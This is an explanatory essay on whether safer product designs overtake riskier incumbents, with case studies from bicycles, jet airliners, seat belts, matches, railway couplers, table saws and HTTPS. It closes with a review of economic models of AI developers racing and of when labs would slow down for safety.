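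It is hard to say how much of this success was due to safety. Smaller wheels made a bicycle easier to mount as well as safer, and a nervous beginner would have valued both. Starley also hadn't held back out of caution while others rushed. An article in IEEE Spectrum treats the modern bicycle as a surprisingly late invention, since engineers had been building far more complicated machines for decades. The bicycle's 1817 ancestor had two equal wheels, and Henry Lawson built a chain-driven safety bicycle in 1879.

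### The Comet and the 707

The British firm de Havilland built the first jet airliner, the Comet. The state airline BOAC put the 36-seat plane into service between London and Johannesburg on 2 May 1952. It flew much faster than piston-engine airliners and cruised where the air is too thin to breathe, so its cabin had to be pressurized. Each flight stretched the metal skin and then relaxed it. That October the American airline Pan Am ordered three Comets of a larger type, when Boeing had only just decided to build a jet prototype.

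Eleven people died when a Comet crashed on take-off at Karachi in March 1953, and 43 when another broke up in a storm near Calcutta that May. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near Elba, killing 35. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, modified the aircraft and resumed service on 23 March, although nobody had established the cause. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

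Investigators at Farnborough put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, from a crack that had started at the corner of an opening. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated loads make a small crack grow until the metal breaks. The aircraft lost near Elba had made about 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900.

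De Havilland had tested a section of the cabin for fatigue, and it had survived about 16,000 cycles of pressure. But its engineers had earlier pumped the same section up to about twice the normal pressure to prove its strength. This had stretched the metal at the corners, which made the section resist fatigue better than an ordinary cabin would. The court of inquiry accepted that the firm had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice. The original flaw therefore looks like an unforeseeable (second-degree) error, but the decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to excuse.

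De Havilland built a stronger version, the Comet 4, which BOAC flew across the Atlantic from 4 October 1958. Pan Am began transatlantic flights with the Boeing 707 on 26 October.

| | Comet 4 | Boeing 707 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical number of seats | about 60 to 80 | about 110 to 180 |
| Number built | about 75 (114 Comets of all types) | about 1,000, including the smaller 720 and some military versions |

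The 707 was clearly a safer design than the first Comet, because its builders added metal strips to stop cracks from spreading through the skin. It is much less clear that the 707 was safer than the Comet 4, which did not repeat the first Comet's fatigue failures. Both the 707 and the Comet 4 later had fatal crashes.

Airlines' orders suggest that size mattered more than safety by then. In October 1955, Pan Am ordered 45 large jets, 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s. BOAC trusted the redesigned Comet enough to order 19 in 1955, yet it ordered 15 Boeing 707s the following year. A 707 could carry about twice as many passengers as a Comet 4 and flew faster, so each seat cost less to fly. Both often had to refuel when flying west across the Atlantic, but in 1959 Boeing brought out a larger 707 that could usually cross without stopping.

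The crashes set de Havilland back more than four years and lost it the orders for its intermediate models. Without the crashes, it might have sold a few hundred Comets before the 707 arrived. It would still have faced a larger and cheaper aircraft, unless it had used the time and money to build a large jet of its own. The Comet probably lost its head start because of safety, but most of the 707's later sales were due to its size, range and cost.

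Boeing had not delayed out of caution either. It started later and flew its prototype in July 1954, three months after the Naples crash. Like light water reactors, it also had military help, because the US Air Force bought hundreds of tankers developed from the same prototype.

### What helped both latecomers?

Buyers of the Rover and the 707 did not have to give up performance for safety. Within a year, the Rover was about as fast as a high-wheeler, and the 707 outperformed the Comet in almost every way that mattered to airlines. By contrast, the tricycle of the 1880s was safe but slow and bulky, and it remained a minority choice. In Arthur's model, a latecomer needs an advantage large enough to outweigh its rival's lead, and for both the Rover and the 707, speed, comfort or capacity supplied much of that advantage.

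Visible accidents mattered less than one might expect. The high-wheeler remained the standard bicycle for a decade even though people knew it could throw riders over the handlebars. Airline passengers, unlike cyclists, could not judge the danger for themselves because they had no way to inspect a cabin for cracks, and BOAC was flying them in Comets again ten weeks after the Elba crash. The government ended the Comet's lead by withdrawing its permission to fly. California's regulator later took similar action against a robotaxi company after a serious crash.

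The Comet's fault also appeared early, when de Havilland had delivered only about 20 production aircraft. If the cabins had lasted 10,000 flights instead of about 1,000, the first break-up might have happened years later, when far more Comets were in service and many more airlines depended on them.

Switching was easy for cyclists. A Rover used the same roads as a high-wheeler and was easier to ride, and its owner lost nothing if a friend kept the older type. Manufacturers could switch too. Hillman, Herbert and Cooper, which had made the Kangaroo, later became the Premier Cycle Company and was producing 20,000 cycles a year in the 1890s. An airline that adopts a new type of aircraft has to retrain pilots and mechanics and buy new spare parts. But few airlines owned jets in 1955, so most would have had to pay those costs whichever jet they chose. Airlines preferred the 707 to the Comet even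 though it needed more room and some airports had to lengthen their runways for it.

New customers helped the safer latecomer in both markets. The safety bicycle attracted many people who were new to cycling, including most of the women who took it up. Boeing sold mainly to established airlines, but these were buying their first jets and had little invested in the Comet. Neither market had a large installed base that drew new buyers to the older design, as the supply of cartridges did in the heater town. These two cases are therefore weak evidence about products with strong network effects.

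Both latecomers also learned from earlier designs. Starley could build on the chain drives of Lawson's bicycle and the Kangaroo. The British inquiry into the Comet crashes near Elba and Naples, which killed 56 people, published its findings in 1955, more than three years before the 707 carried its first paying passengers. De Havilland's test pilot John Cunningham later recalled American manufacturers admitting that the same thing could have happened to them. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how latecomers can overtake pioneers through innovation, but Boeing also gained from knowing how the Comet had failed, and it got that knowledge almost free.

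## Can a standard or a free licence make the safer design the default?

Boeing learned from the Comet's failure without bearing the losses. The owner of a safer design can also deliberately let rivals use it for free, and an industry can adopt such a design as its standard. If rivals then copy it, buyers get the safer design by default.

Owners or industries have tried standards or free licences for seat belts, matches, railway couplers, table saws and web encryption. The safer design became the default in every case except table saws and Europe's railways. But free use was rarely enough. Laws completed the switch for seat belts, matches and American couplers, and pressure from browser makers had a similar effect on web encryption.

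### Volvo's belt

In the 1950s the usual seat belt was a single strap across the lap, like the ones Ford sold in 1956. In a fast crash it could injure the organs beneath it, and it didn't stop the chest from hitting the steering wheel. Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at Saab, joined Volvo in 1958 and added a diagonal strap across the chest. The two straps met at a low anchor beside the hip, and the wearer could fasten them with one hand. Volvo made this three-point belt standard equipment and let other car makers use the design for free.

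Accounts disagree about when the first car with the belt as standard went on sale. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an article from the German patent office (DPMA), says that it went on sale in Sweden in 1958. Volvo (2009) gives 13 August 1959, when a dealer in Kristianstad received a PV544. Volvo's date is more convincing because Bohlin applied for the patent only on 29 August 1958, and the German article may have confused the application with the sale.

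The date of the free licence matters more. Volvo describes the patent as open and mentions no delay, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision to share the design around 1963. If the patent was open from the start, American carmakers could have used a better belt for free for more than eight years before a federal rule forced them to improve theirs. If Volvo only shared it around 1963, they had about half as long. Neither source cites a document from the time.

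Seat belts spread quickly in Sweden, where more than three quarters of new cars had them by 1961, according to DPMA, though that figure seems to include belts of every kind. Elsewhere, Volvo admits, the three-point belt "did not achieve an immediate breakthrough". Volvo launched it in the United States in 1963, with crash tests showing that it protected people much better than other belts. But American carmakers were settling on lap belts, which several states had begun to require.

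In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. Volvo says belts reduced injuries in the study by about 50 to 60 per cent, while Lemelson-MIT says up to 75 per cent. Regulators issued the American rule on front-seat belts early in 1967, months before Bohlin spoke, so Lemelson-MIT's claim that the study helped to inspire the rule is doubtful. The rule took effect in January 1968. Many American makers met it with separate lap and shoulder straps, which were awkward to use, and generally joined the two only for their 1974 models, when the rules changed again.

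Germany required seat belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but at first it did not penalise those who refused. Only about 60 per cent of people complied. On 1 August 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and use rose to over 90 per cent.

A seat belt roughly halves its wearer's risk of dying in a crash. If people who refuse belts crash as often as everyone else, putting a belt in every car prevents 7.5 per cent of deaths when 15 per cent of people wear one, as in America before the 1980s. It prevents 30 per cent when 60 per cent wear one, as in Germany before the fine, and 45 per cent when 90 per cent do, as in Germany after it. Most of the benefit therefore depended on getting people to wear belts, which a free patent could not do.

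### Matches that poisoned the people who made them

The popular "strike-anywhere" match of the nineteenth century had white phosphorus in its head. Factory workers who breathed the fumes could develop phossy jaw, which rotted the jawbone so badly that surgeons often had to remove it. The phosphorus did customers little harm (though children sometimes poisoned themselves by sucking match heads), so they had little reason to pay for a safer match.

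A safer match went on sale in the 1850s. Swedish makers used red phosphorus, a much less poisonous form of phosphorus, and put it on the side of the box instead of in the match. But the match lit only on its own box, and many people preferred one they could strike on a wall or a boot. In 1891 the Salvation Army opened a London factory that made safety matches and paid its workers better. Its matches cost more than its rivals', and the factory lasted only about ten years.

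In 1898 two French chemists patented a match that used phosphorus sesquisulfide, a compound that did not cause phossy jaw. It lit on any rough surface, so customers had nothing new to learn. Diamond Match, the largest American maker, acquired the American rights. But white phosphorus was slightly cheaper, so a firm that switched alone would have had higher costs than its rivals.

In 1910 John Andrews, who had investigated the factories for the US Bureau of Labor, reported more than 100 cases of phossy jaw. Several European countries had already agreed to ban white phosphorus matches. Supporters of an American bill planned to tax the matches out of existence, but opponents objected that this would leave every other maker dependent on Diamond's patent. Diamond first offered its rivals licences, then gave up the patent in January 1911 after an appeal from President Taft.

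Congress passed a tax on white phosphorus matches in April 1912. The tax was 2 cents per hundred matches, or 10 cents on a box of 500, more than such a box usually cost. Once it took effect in July 1913, no American factory could make these matches at a profit.

The main effect of releasing the patent was political, because it answered the strongest objection to a common rule. The safer paste still cost as much to mix as before. Diamond also gained from the rule, since it could now switch to the safer match without being undercut.

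### A coupler is only as good as the one it meets

American railway workers used to join freight wagons with a link and pin. As one wagon rolled towards another, a brakeman stood between them, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Many brakemen lost fingers or hands, and some were crushed to death. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler shaped like a half-closed hand. When two wagons met, the couplers locked together by themselves.

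A railway that bought Janney couplers got little from them at first, because its wagons spent much of their time attached to other companies' wagons. If 10 per cent of all wagons have the new coupler and trains are random mixtures, only 1 per cent of the joints (0.1 × 0.1) are automatic. When half the wagons have it, a quarter of the joints are automatic and half are mixed, with a new coupler on one side and an old one on the other. Mixed joints could be more dangerous for the brakeman than a link and pin.

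By the 1880s inventors had also patented many rival couplers, most of which did not fit one another. The Master Car Builders' Association, which represented the railways' wagon engineers, tested some of them and in 1887 chose Janney's type as its standard. Janney's side then waived its patent rights to the contour, the shape of the parts that have to fit together, but kept its rights to the rest of the mechanism. This was less than Volvo gave away, but it let any manufacturer sell a coupler that would lock with Janney's.

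Six years later only a minority of freight wagons had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress required them on trains that crossed state lines, with a deadline that was postponed several times, finally to August 1900. Coupling accidents fell from nearly 11,000 in 1892 to just over 2,000 in 1902, while the number of railway workers grew. Their share of all accidents to railway workers fell from 38 per cent between 1877 and 1887 to 4 per cent in 1902. The law was not the only cause, since some railways would have converted without it, but a standard with free use of the contour had not led most railways to convert.

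On most European freight trains, a worker still steps between the wagons and lifts a heavy screw coupling onto a hook. European railways planned a shared automatic coupler in the 1960s and 1970s, but abandoned it because of the cost and because so many countries would have had to change together. Japan had switched to automatic couplers in July 1925. Its state railway hung the new couplers beneath its wagons in advance, then stopped freight traffic and fitted most of them within days. A single owner could order the switch in Japan, whereas European wagons belong to many companies and cross many borders.

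Europe is now trying again with Digital Automatic Coupling. According to Rail Cargo Group, an Austrian operator, the new coupler also carries power and data along the train, which lets crews automate brake tests. This gives freight companies a commercial reason to want it as well as a safety reason. But Railway News' *DAC4EU Consortium Completes EUR 30M DAC Project in Germany* reports that a €30 million pilot has ended with no published timetable for converting Europe's roughly 400,000 freight wagons. It also reports that no operator gains by paying for conversion alone, which is the same problem the brakemen faced.

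Governments are paying for some of the first steps. Switzerland has committed €193 million, according to RailTarget. Germany's transport ministry has been preparing to fund "pioneer trains", and Trainvave's *Digital Automatic Coupling (DAK)* said the first calls for applications were expected in the second half of 2026. Starting with whole trains makes sense because if 10 per cent of wagons have the new coupler and stay together, nearly all of their joints are automatic. If the same wagons were scattered at random, most would be joined to wagons with old couplers.

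Engineers are also working on a hybrid coupler, according to a June 2026 update from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research programme. A locomotive with a hybrid coupler can pull both old and new wagons. American makers had solved the same problem by cutting a slot in the Janney coupler so it could take an old link.

RailTarget reports that the first large-scale commercial tests will begin in 2027, with international trains carrying different cargoes. The 36-month project is meant to inform a Europe-wide decision, which may therefore not come until about 2030. Critics object mainly to the cost, according to Railway Supply's *OnRail to run Digital Automatic Coupling tests in Norway*.

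### The saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and users sometimes push a finger into it along with the wood. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, found a way to stop the blade in less than five milliseconds. The saw applies a small voltage to the blade. When skin touches the blade, the electrical signal changes and triggers a brake that jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. Adler (2017) recounts in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass tested it with hot dogs, then with his own finger, and needed only a plaster.

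Gass offered licences to the large saw makers from 2000, but none put the brake into production. Most thought it too expensive and feared lawsuits if it failed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. They may also have feared that once one company sold a saw with the brake, injured customers could sue the others for leaving it out. SawStop, which Gass and two colleagues founded, later alleged that the makers had met in October 2001 and agreed that all would adopt the technology or none would.

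In 2015 an appeal court let that boycott claim go forward but rejected SawStop's claim that its rivals had corrupted the industry's standard-setting (Midpage's summary of *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015)). SawStop lost its later appeal (*SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*), so the boycott remains an allegation. The fear of lawsuits was reasonable. A man injured on a Ryobi saw pointed to SawStop as the safer alternative, and a jury awarded him $1.5 million, although it found him 35 per cent at fault (Midpage's *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc* (2011)).

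SawStop began selling its own saws in November 2004 and eventually led the market in its class, but the brake did not become the default. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900 in 2023, while the cheapest ordinary saws cost less than $150.

The rest of the industry relied on better blade guards, which its voluntary standard required from 2010. Emergency departments treated about 30,100 people for blade injuries that year and about 30,000 in 2021, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Users have to take the guard off for some cuts, and many leave it off. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes the voluntary standard, held votes in 2015 and 2016 on requiring flesh-sensing brakes, but the proposal failed both times.

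In 2003, Gass and his colleagues petitioned the commission for a mandatory rule. The rule the commission proposed in 2023 would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a probe standing in for a finger moved into the blade at one metre per second. Makers could have met that limit in any way they liked. The commission expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 per cent.

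The commission estimated that the brake would prevent $3,153 of harm over the life of a typical bench saw, the small portable kind, at a cost of $338 to $1,210. About 69 per cent of that harm was pain and suffering, which the commission valued from jury awards. Without pain and suffering, the benefit would be about $980, less than the higher cost estimate. The rule's advantage for the cheapest saws was therefore large, but it depended on the value placed on a lost finger beyond medical bills and lost wages.

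Buyers should have been willing to pay for much of this protection themselves, since users suffer most of the harm. Adler, one of the commissioners, estimated that about a quarter of it falls on everyone else through insurance and taxes. Each year there is roughly one medically treated injury for every 180 bench saws, or one for every 18 over a ten-year life. Either most buyers underrate that risk or they value avoiding it much less than juries do, though some may be unable to afford the extra cost. A few people who wrote to oppose the rule owned SawStop saws but wanted others to keep the choice.

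SawStop wanted the government to require this kind of technology, but it made its campaign harder by defending its patents. Bosch sold a rival saw that pulled the blade under the table without damaging it, and in January 2017 SawStop obtained an order banning imports of the Bosch saw. Opponents of the rule warned that SawStop "could demand any license terms it wants", according to Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*.

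In February 2024 SawStop promised to give the public one important patent on the day a rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Two commissioners criticised the promise, pointing out that the company had more than 100 patents and that its chief executive had declined to commit to licensing the others on reasonable terms (*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*, 2024). That May SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian maker with a different safety system, over three of those other patents. The two companies settled in July (Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*).

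Feldman later became the commission's acting chairman. The commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and formally withdrew it that September in CPSC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission had also objected to making companies use one firm's patented technology, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

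The condition for SawStop's gift was therefore never met. As of 2026, American shops can still sell saws without a brake, and the commission would have to issue a new proposal to change that. Some of SawStop's patents have expired, and Felder and Altendorf sell saws with other safety systems, but Felder's is limited to industrial machines costing $15,000 or more, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*.

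### How encryption became normal on the web

When a browser loads a web page without encryption, anyone who controls part of the connection, such as the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter the page. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents this. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a file that browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. For years most certificates cost money, and website owners had to install and renew them by hand.

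The company StartCom had long given away basic certificates, yet most page loads remained unencrypted. Its customers still had to obtain and renew the certificates by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that opened to the public in December 2015, offered free certificates and software that could obtain and renew them automatically. An established certificate company vouched for the new service so that existing browsers would accept its certificates. Let's Encrypt also published its method for automating certificates, which became an internet standard in 2019 and which other certificate companies could use.

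No general law required websites to encrypt their pages, but browser makers had similar power. In January 2017, Google's Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. In July 2018, it extended the label to every unencrypted page. From then on, if the owner of an unencrypted site did nothing, Chrome users who visited it saw a warning.

Let's Encrypt has published these figures, which come from users of the Firefox browser:

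| Date | Share of page loads that were encrypted |
|---|---|
| Late 2015 | under 40% |
| June 2017 | 58% |
| February 2020 | 81% |

The share rose by about 12 percentage points a year up to June 2017 and by about 9 a year after that. Chrome's broadest warning came in the slower period, so it can't have been the only cause, though growth may have slowed partly because the remaining sites were the hardest to persuade. Let's Encrypt wasn't the only cause either. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance had alarmed many companies in 2013. In 2014, Google had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and Cloudflare, which delivers pages for millions of websites, had started to encrypt its customers' sites for free.

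Since 2020 the Firefox figure has stayed at around 80 per cent. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would make encryption the default a year later by asking users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site.

### What a free licence leaves undone

A rival will voluntarily copy a safety feature if customers will pay more for it than it costs to add, including any licence fee. Suppose the fee is £5 and the parts and labour cost £20. Waiving the fee changes the rival's decision only if customers would pay between £20 and £25 for the feature.

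Table saw makers faced large costs besides the licence fee. SawStop estimated in 2012 that the brake added $58 to the cost of making each saw, and another company estimated $74. Even the lower figure, which excludes the cost of any redesign, is 45 per cent of the price of the cheapest saw on sale in 2023. Ausness's *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* lists the usual reasons why a new technology fails commercially: high cost, weak demand, resistance from competitors or workers, social habits and missing infrastructure. A free licence addresses only part of the cost and, sometimes, one reason for the resistance.

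| Safer design | What its owner or backers gave away | What still stood in the way | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | The use of the patent | Cost, and people who would not wear it | Rules on fitting, then fines |
| Sesquisulfide match | The whole patent | A slightly higher cost | A tax on the dangerous match |
| Janney coupler | Rights to the shape of the parts that meet | Cost, and old couplers on other wagons | The 1893 law |
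| SawStop brake | One patent, if a rule took effect | Cost, other patents and weak demand | Nothing so far |
| HTTPS | Certificates, software and a published method | Owners who saw no need to act | Automation and browser warnings |

Compatibility was a serious problem only for the couplers. A driver with a seat belt is safer whether or not other drivers have one, and a browser can open both encrypted and unencrypted pages. A free licence is most useful against a network effect when it covers the parts that have to fit together, as Janney's did, but it can't make anyone convert first.

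In other cases, the safer design depends on users' habits. Drivers have to fasten a seat belt on every trip, and table saw users can take the guard off. An open release can put such a device into every product without getting people to use it. The sesquisulfide match, the automatic coupler and the self-renewing certificate required little of their users, so they worked once they were in place.

Giving a design away may help most by making it easier to pass a common rule. Lawmakers are reluctant to require something that one company controls, and rivals who dislike the cost of a rule can object to the monopoly instead. Diamond removed that objection by giving up its control before Congress voted. SawStop promised to give up only part of its control, and only after a rule passed, and by then its lawsuits had made the promise hard to trust. Its caution was understandable, because if it had released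 its patents and no rule had followed, it would have lost its main advantage for nothing. But it could have offered a binding licence to all the patents a rival would need, at a fixed low royalty, to take effect with the rule. That would have protected SawStop if the rule failed and answered the commissioners' question about the other patents.

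## What do models and experiments say about AI races?

Like SawStop with its patents, an AI developer that slows down for safety may give up its advantage for nothing, because its rivals may carry on. Researchers can't rerun the AI industry with a slower leader, so they have studied simplified races, mostly in theoretical models and once with paid volunteers, to find out when a developer would slow down anyway. Most of this work is about developers abandoning precautions rather than safer developers losing customers to faster rivals.

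### Several teams and one prize

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) models several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, having more teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger. More surprisingly, according to the abstract, so can information about rivals.

In an invented example, each team has a random skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level in the same range. The safety level is the chance that the team's AI turns out harmless, but safety also slows the team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity is total, meaning that a team values a rival's harmless AI no more than a disaster.

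If neither of two teams knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Cutting that level by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, and at 0.5 that gain equals the loss from being less safe. With five teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by reducing safety, and the safety level falls to 0.2. If the two teams valued each other's success half as much as their own, both would choose full safety.

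If the two hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The weaker team would give up all safety to overtake, so the stronger team can stay ahead only if its level of safety is no greater than its lead in skill. When skills are random, that lead averages a third of the full range.

In this model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others, so the leader can use information only to work out how far it can cut safety and still win. In later models, rivals can observe and respond to each other, and information usually improves safety.

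### A race in rounds

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, divided the race into rounds. In each round a developer either follows safety procedures or skips them. Each round has a benefit of 4 to divide between two developers. Following the procedures costs 1, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the two split the benefit in proportion to their speeds, one developer's payoffs are:

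| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| Plays unsafe | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

Unsafe play pays better whatever the rival does. Two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, so this is not yet a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes one because an unsafe developer risks a disaster that would make it lose everything it has earned. Whoever completes the last round first also wins a final prize of 10,000.

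In a short race, the prize is much larger than the payoffs from each round. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, two developers can expect half the prize each, whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe developers get it 1.5 times as fast, so they do better per round if the risk of disaster is below a third (at a third, 1.5 × 2/3 = 1).

If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to play safe or unsafe, playing safe wins an average of 0.25 of the prize, because it wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Playing unsafe wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of 0.75. Unsafe play is also 1.5 times as fast, which raises its average to 1.125. Playing safe is therefore better only if the chance of escaping disaster when playing unsafe is below 0.25/1.125, or 22 per cent.

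When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all be better off playing safe, but they play unsafe because they imitate whoever earns most. Above 78 per cent they play safe without any rule. Han and colleagues argue that below 33 per cent a safety rule would do harm by delaying the benefits. That last conclusion needs care because they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. They show that these thresholds don't change if a disaster also hurts the other racers, but counting harm to people outside the race would justify a rule at lower risks.

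Safety is easier to sustain when the prize is so distant that earnings from each round matter more than the prize. At a 60 per cent risk, an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects to earn 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96 a round, slightly less than the 1 it would earn by staying safe. In the simulations at that risk, unsafe developers take over the short races, while developers that always play safe or copy their rival's last move take over the long ones. A race can therefore become more dangerous when developers believe the finish is near, even if they are wrong.

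### When would two firms slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, gives the more general treatment.

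In the later model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms that always go at full speed are *racing*, and firms that stay level with safety knowledge are *pacing*. The model's equilibria are situations in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

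Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 60 per cent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by 40 per cent. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half that speed, and that the danger is the same no matter how far the firms are ahead of that knowledge.

If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent if both pace. Racing therefore adds 10 per cent a year, and the firms race if the danger is smaller than that. A leading firm that slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 60 per cent, but it will still slow down if the danger is above 30 per cent a year. Endless racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

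Between 10 and 30 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would prefer the pacing equilibrium, but neither can reach it by slowing down alone, much as no household in the heater town could profitably switch alone.

Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Their model includes only lost profits, and they note that firms would pace more readily if they also cared about harm to the public. Without such concern, the two firms in the example would race at a danger of 9 per cent a year, which amounts to about a 59 per cent chance of disaster over ten years.

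### What must each firm know about the other?

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice at once that a competitor has sped up. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, a firm can speed up unnoticed and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year and the danger is 15 per cent a year, pacing survives a delay of up to about 15 months. If the danger is 11 per cent, the limit falls to about three months. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the delay.

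*Racing to Ruin* models a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress would not be worth the danger even if its rival had stopped. Stopping there is safe because the rival will see it and stop too.

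If news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates. The race can then continue with neither firm choosing to stop, even though disaster is certain. With the paper's illustrative numbers, this happens when news takes more than 15 periods on average to arrive.

Firms may also suspect that a rival would keep racing no matter what it observed. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, every equilibrium is an endless race if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9 per cent. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may stop at once or race for ever. Above 17 per cent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium for rational firms.

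These levels of trust look easy to reach only because the illustration assumes a 63 per cent chance of disaster in every period of development. If the chance were 45 per cent, firms would need a belief of at least 38 per cent to rule out the endless race. Firms need more trust when the danger is less extreme because they then lose more by stopping alone.

Faster news about a rival can also make things worse, until it becomes fast enough. Two firms might plan to stop on the same date, but if each will soon learn whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it has checked. In the illustration, with trust at about 8 per cent, the firms no longer stop together when the average delay is cut from three periods to one. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to just over half a period. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency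 double-edged for this reason. The result suggests that a slow or partial reporting scheme could be worse than none where trust is low.

### Three labs and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which lowers the danger. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy them all.

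| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three slows alone | 0.06%, and 35% at its rivals | about 20 months at its rivals | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule for three labs, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
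| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs are inputs, based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in one of its scenarios. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, that labs spend 5 per cent of it on safety research, that half of the industry's final value goes to the winner of the prize, and that labs discount the future by 0.25 per cent a month. Gan then fixes the research share at 50 per cent and works out how much an early arrival must matter for racing labs to choose that share. It must matter enough that a lab a year ahead of two rivals level with each other would win the prize 55 per cent of the time.

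The model adds a comparison with a common rule, meaning the single research share that would be best for the labs jointly. The gap between racing and the common rule is large because a racing lab accepts a delay only if it greatly improves the chance of survival. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to the lab through discounting and another 2.5 per cent through a better chance of the prize, or 2.75 per cent in all. But a catastrophe would destroy three labs, and each counts only its own loss. A month's delay must therefore improve the labs' chance of survival by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent, before a racing lab accepts it. Under a common rule, no lab reduces its chance of the prize by waiting and the labs count the whole loss, so an improvement of 0.25 per cent is enough.

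The reward for a head start and an externality between the labs both add to the risk of racing. How much each contributes depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, the reward explains about 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes. If the chance is 25 per cent, the reward explains 44 per cent and the externality explains more. The common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the more dangerous case.

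Restraint by one lab helps much less than a common rule. If one lab drops to the share that the rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the rule's reduction in risk. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that a developer that pauses alone lets others set the pace, but the lab's restraint still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points.

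Gan also finds that open source would slow the labs to the same pace as the common rule, provided every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, so each would have to take into account all of the danger its research added. This goes further than the open releases in the last section, such as Volvo's release of one seat belt design, because the labs would share everything they learned about making better models.

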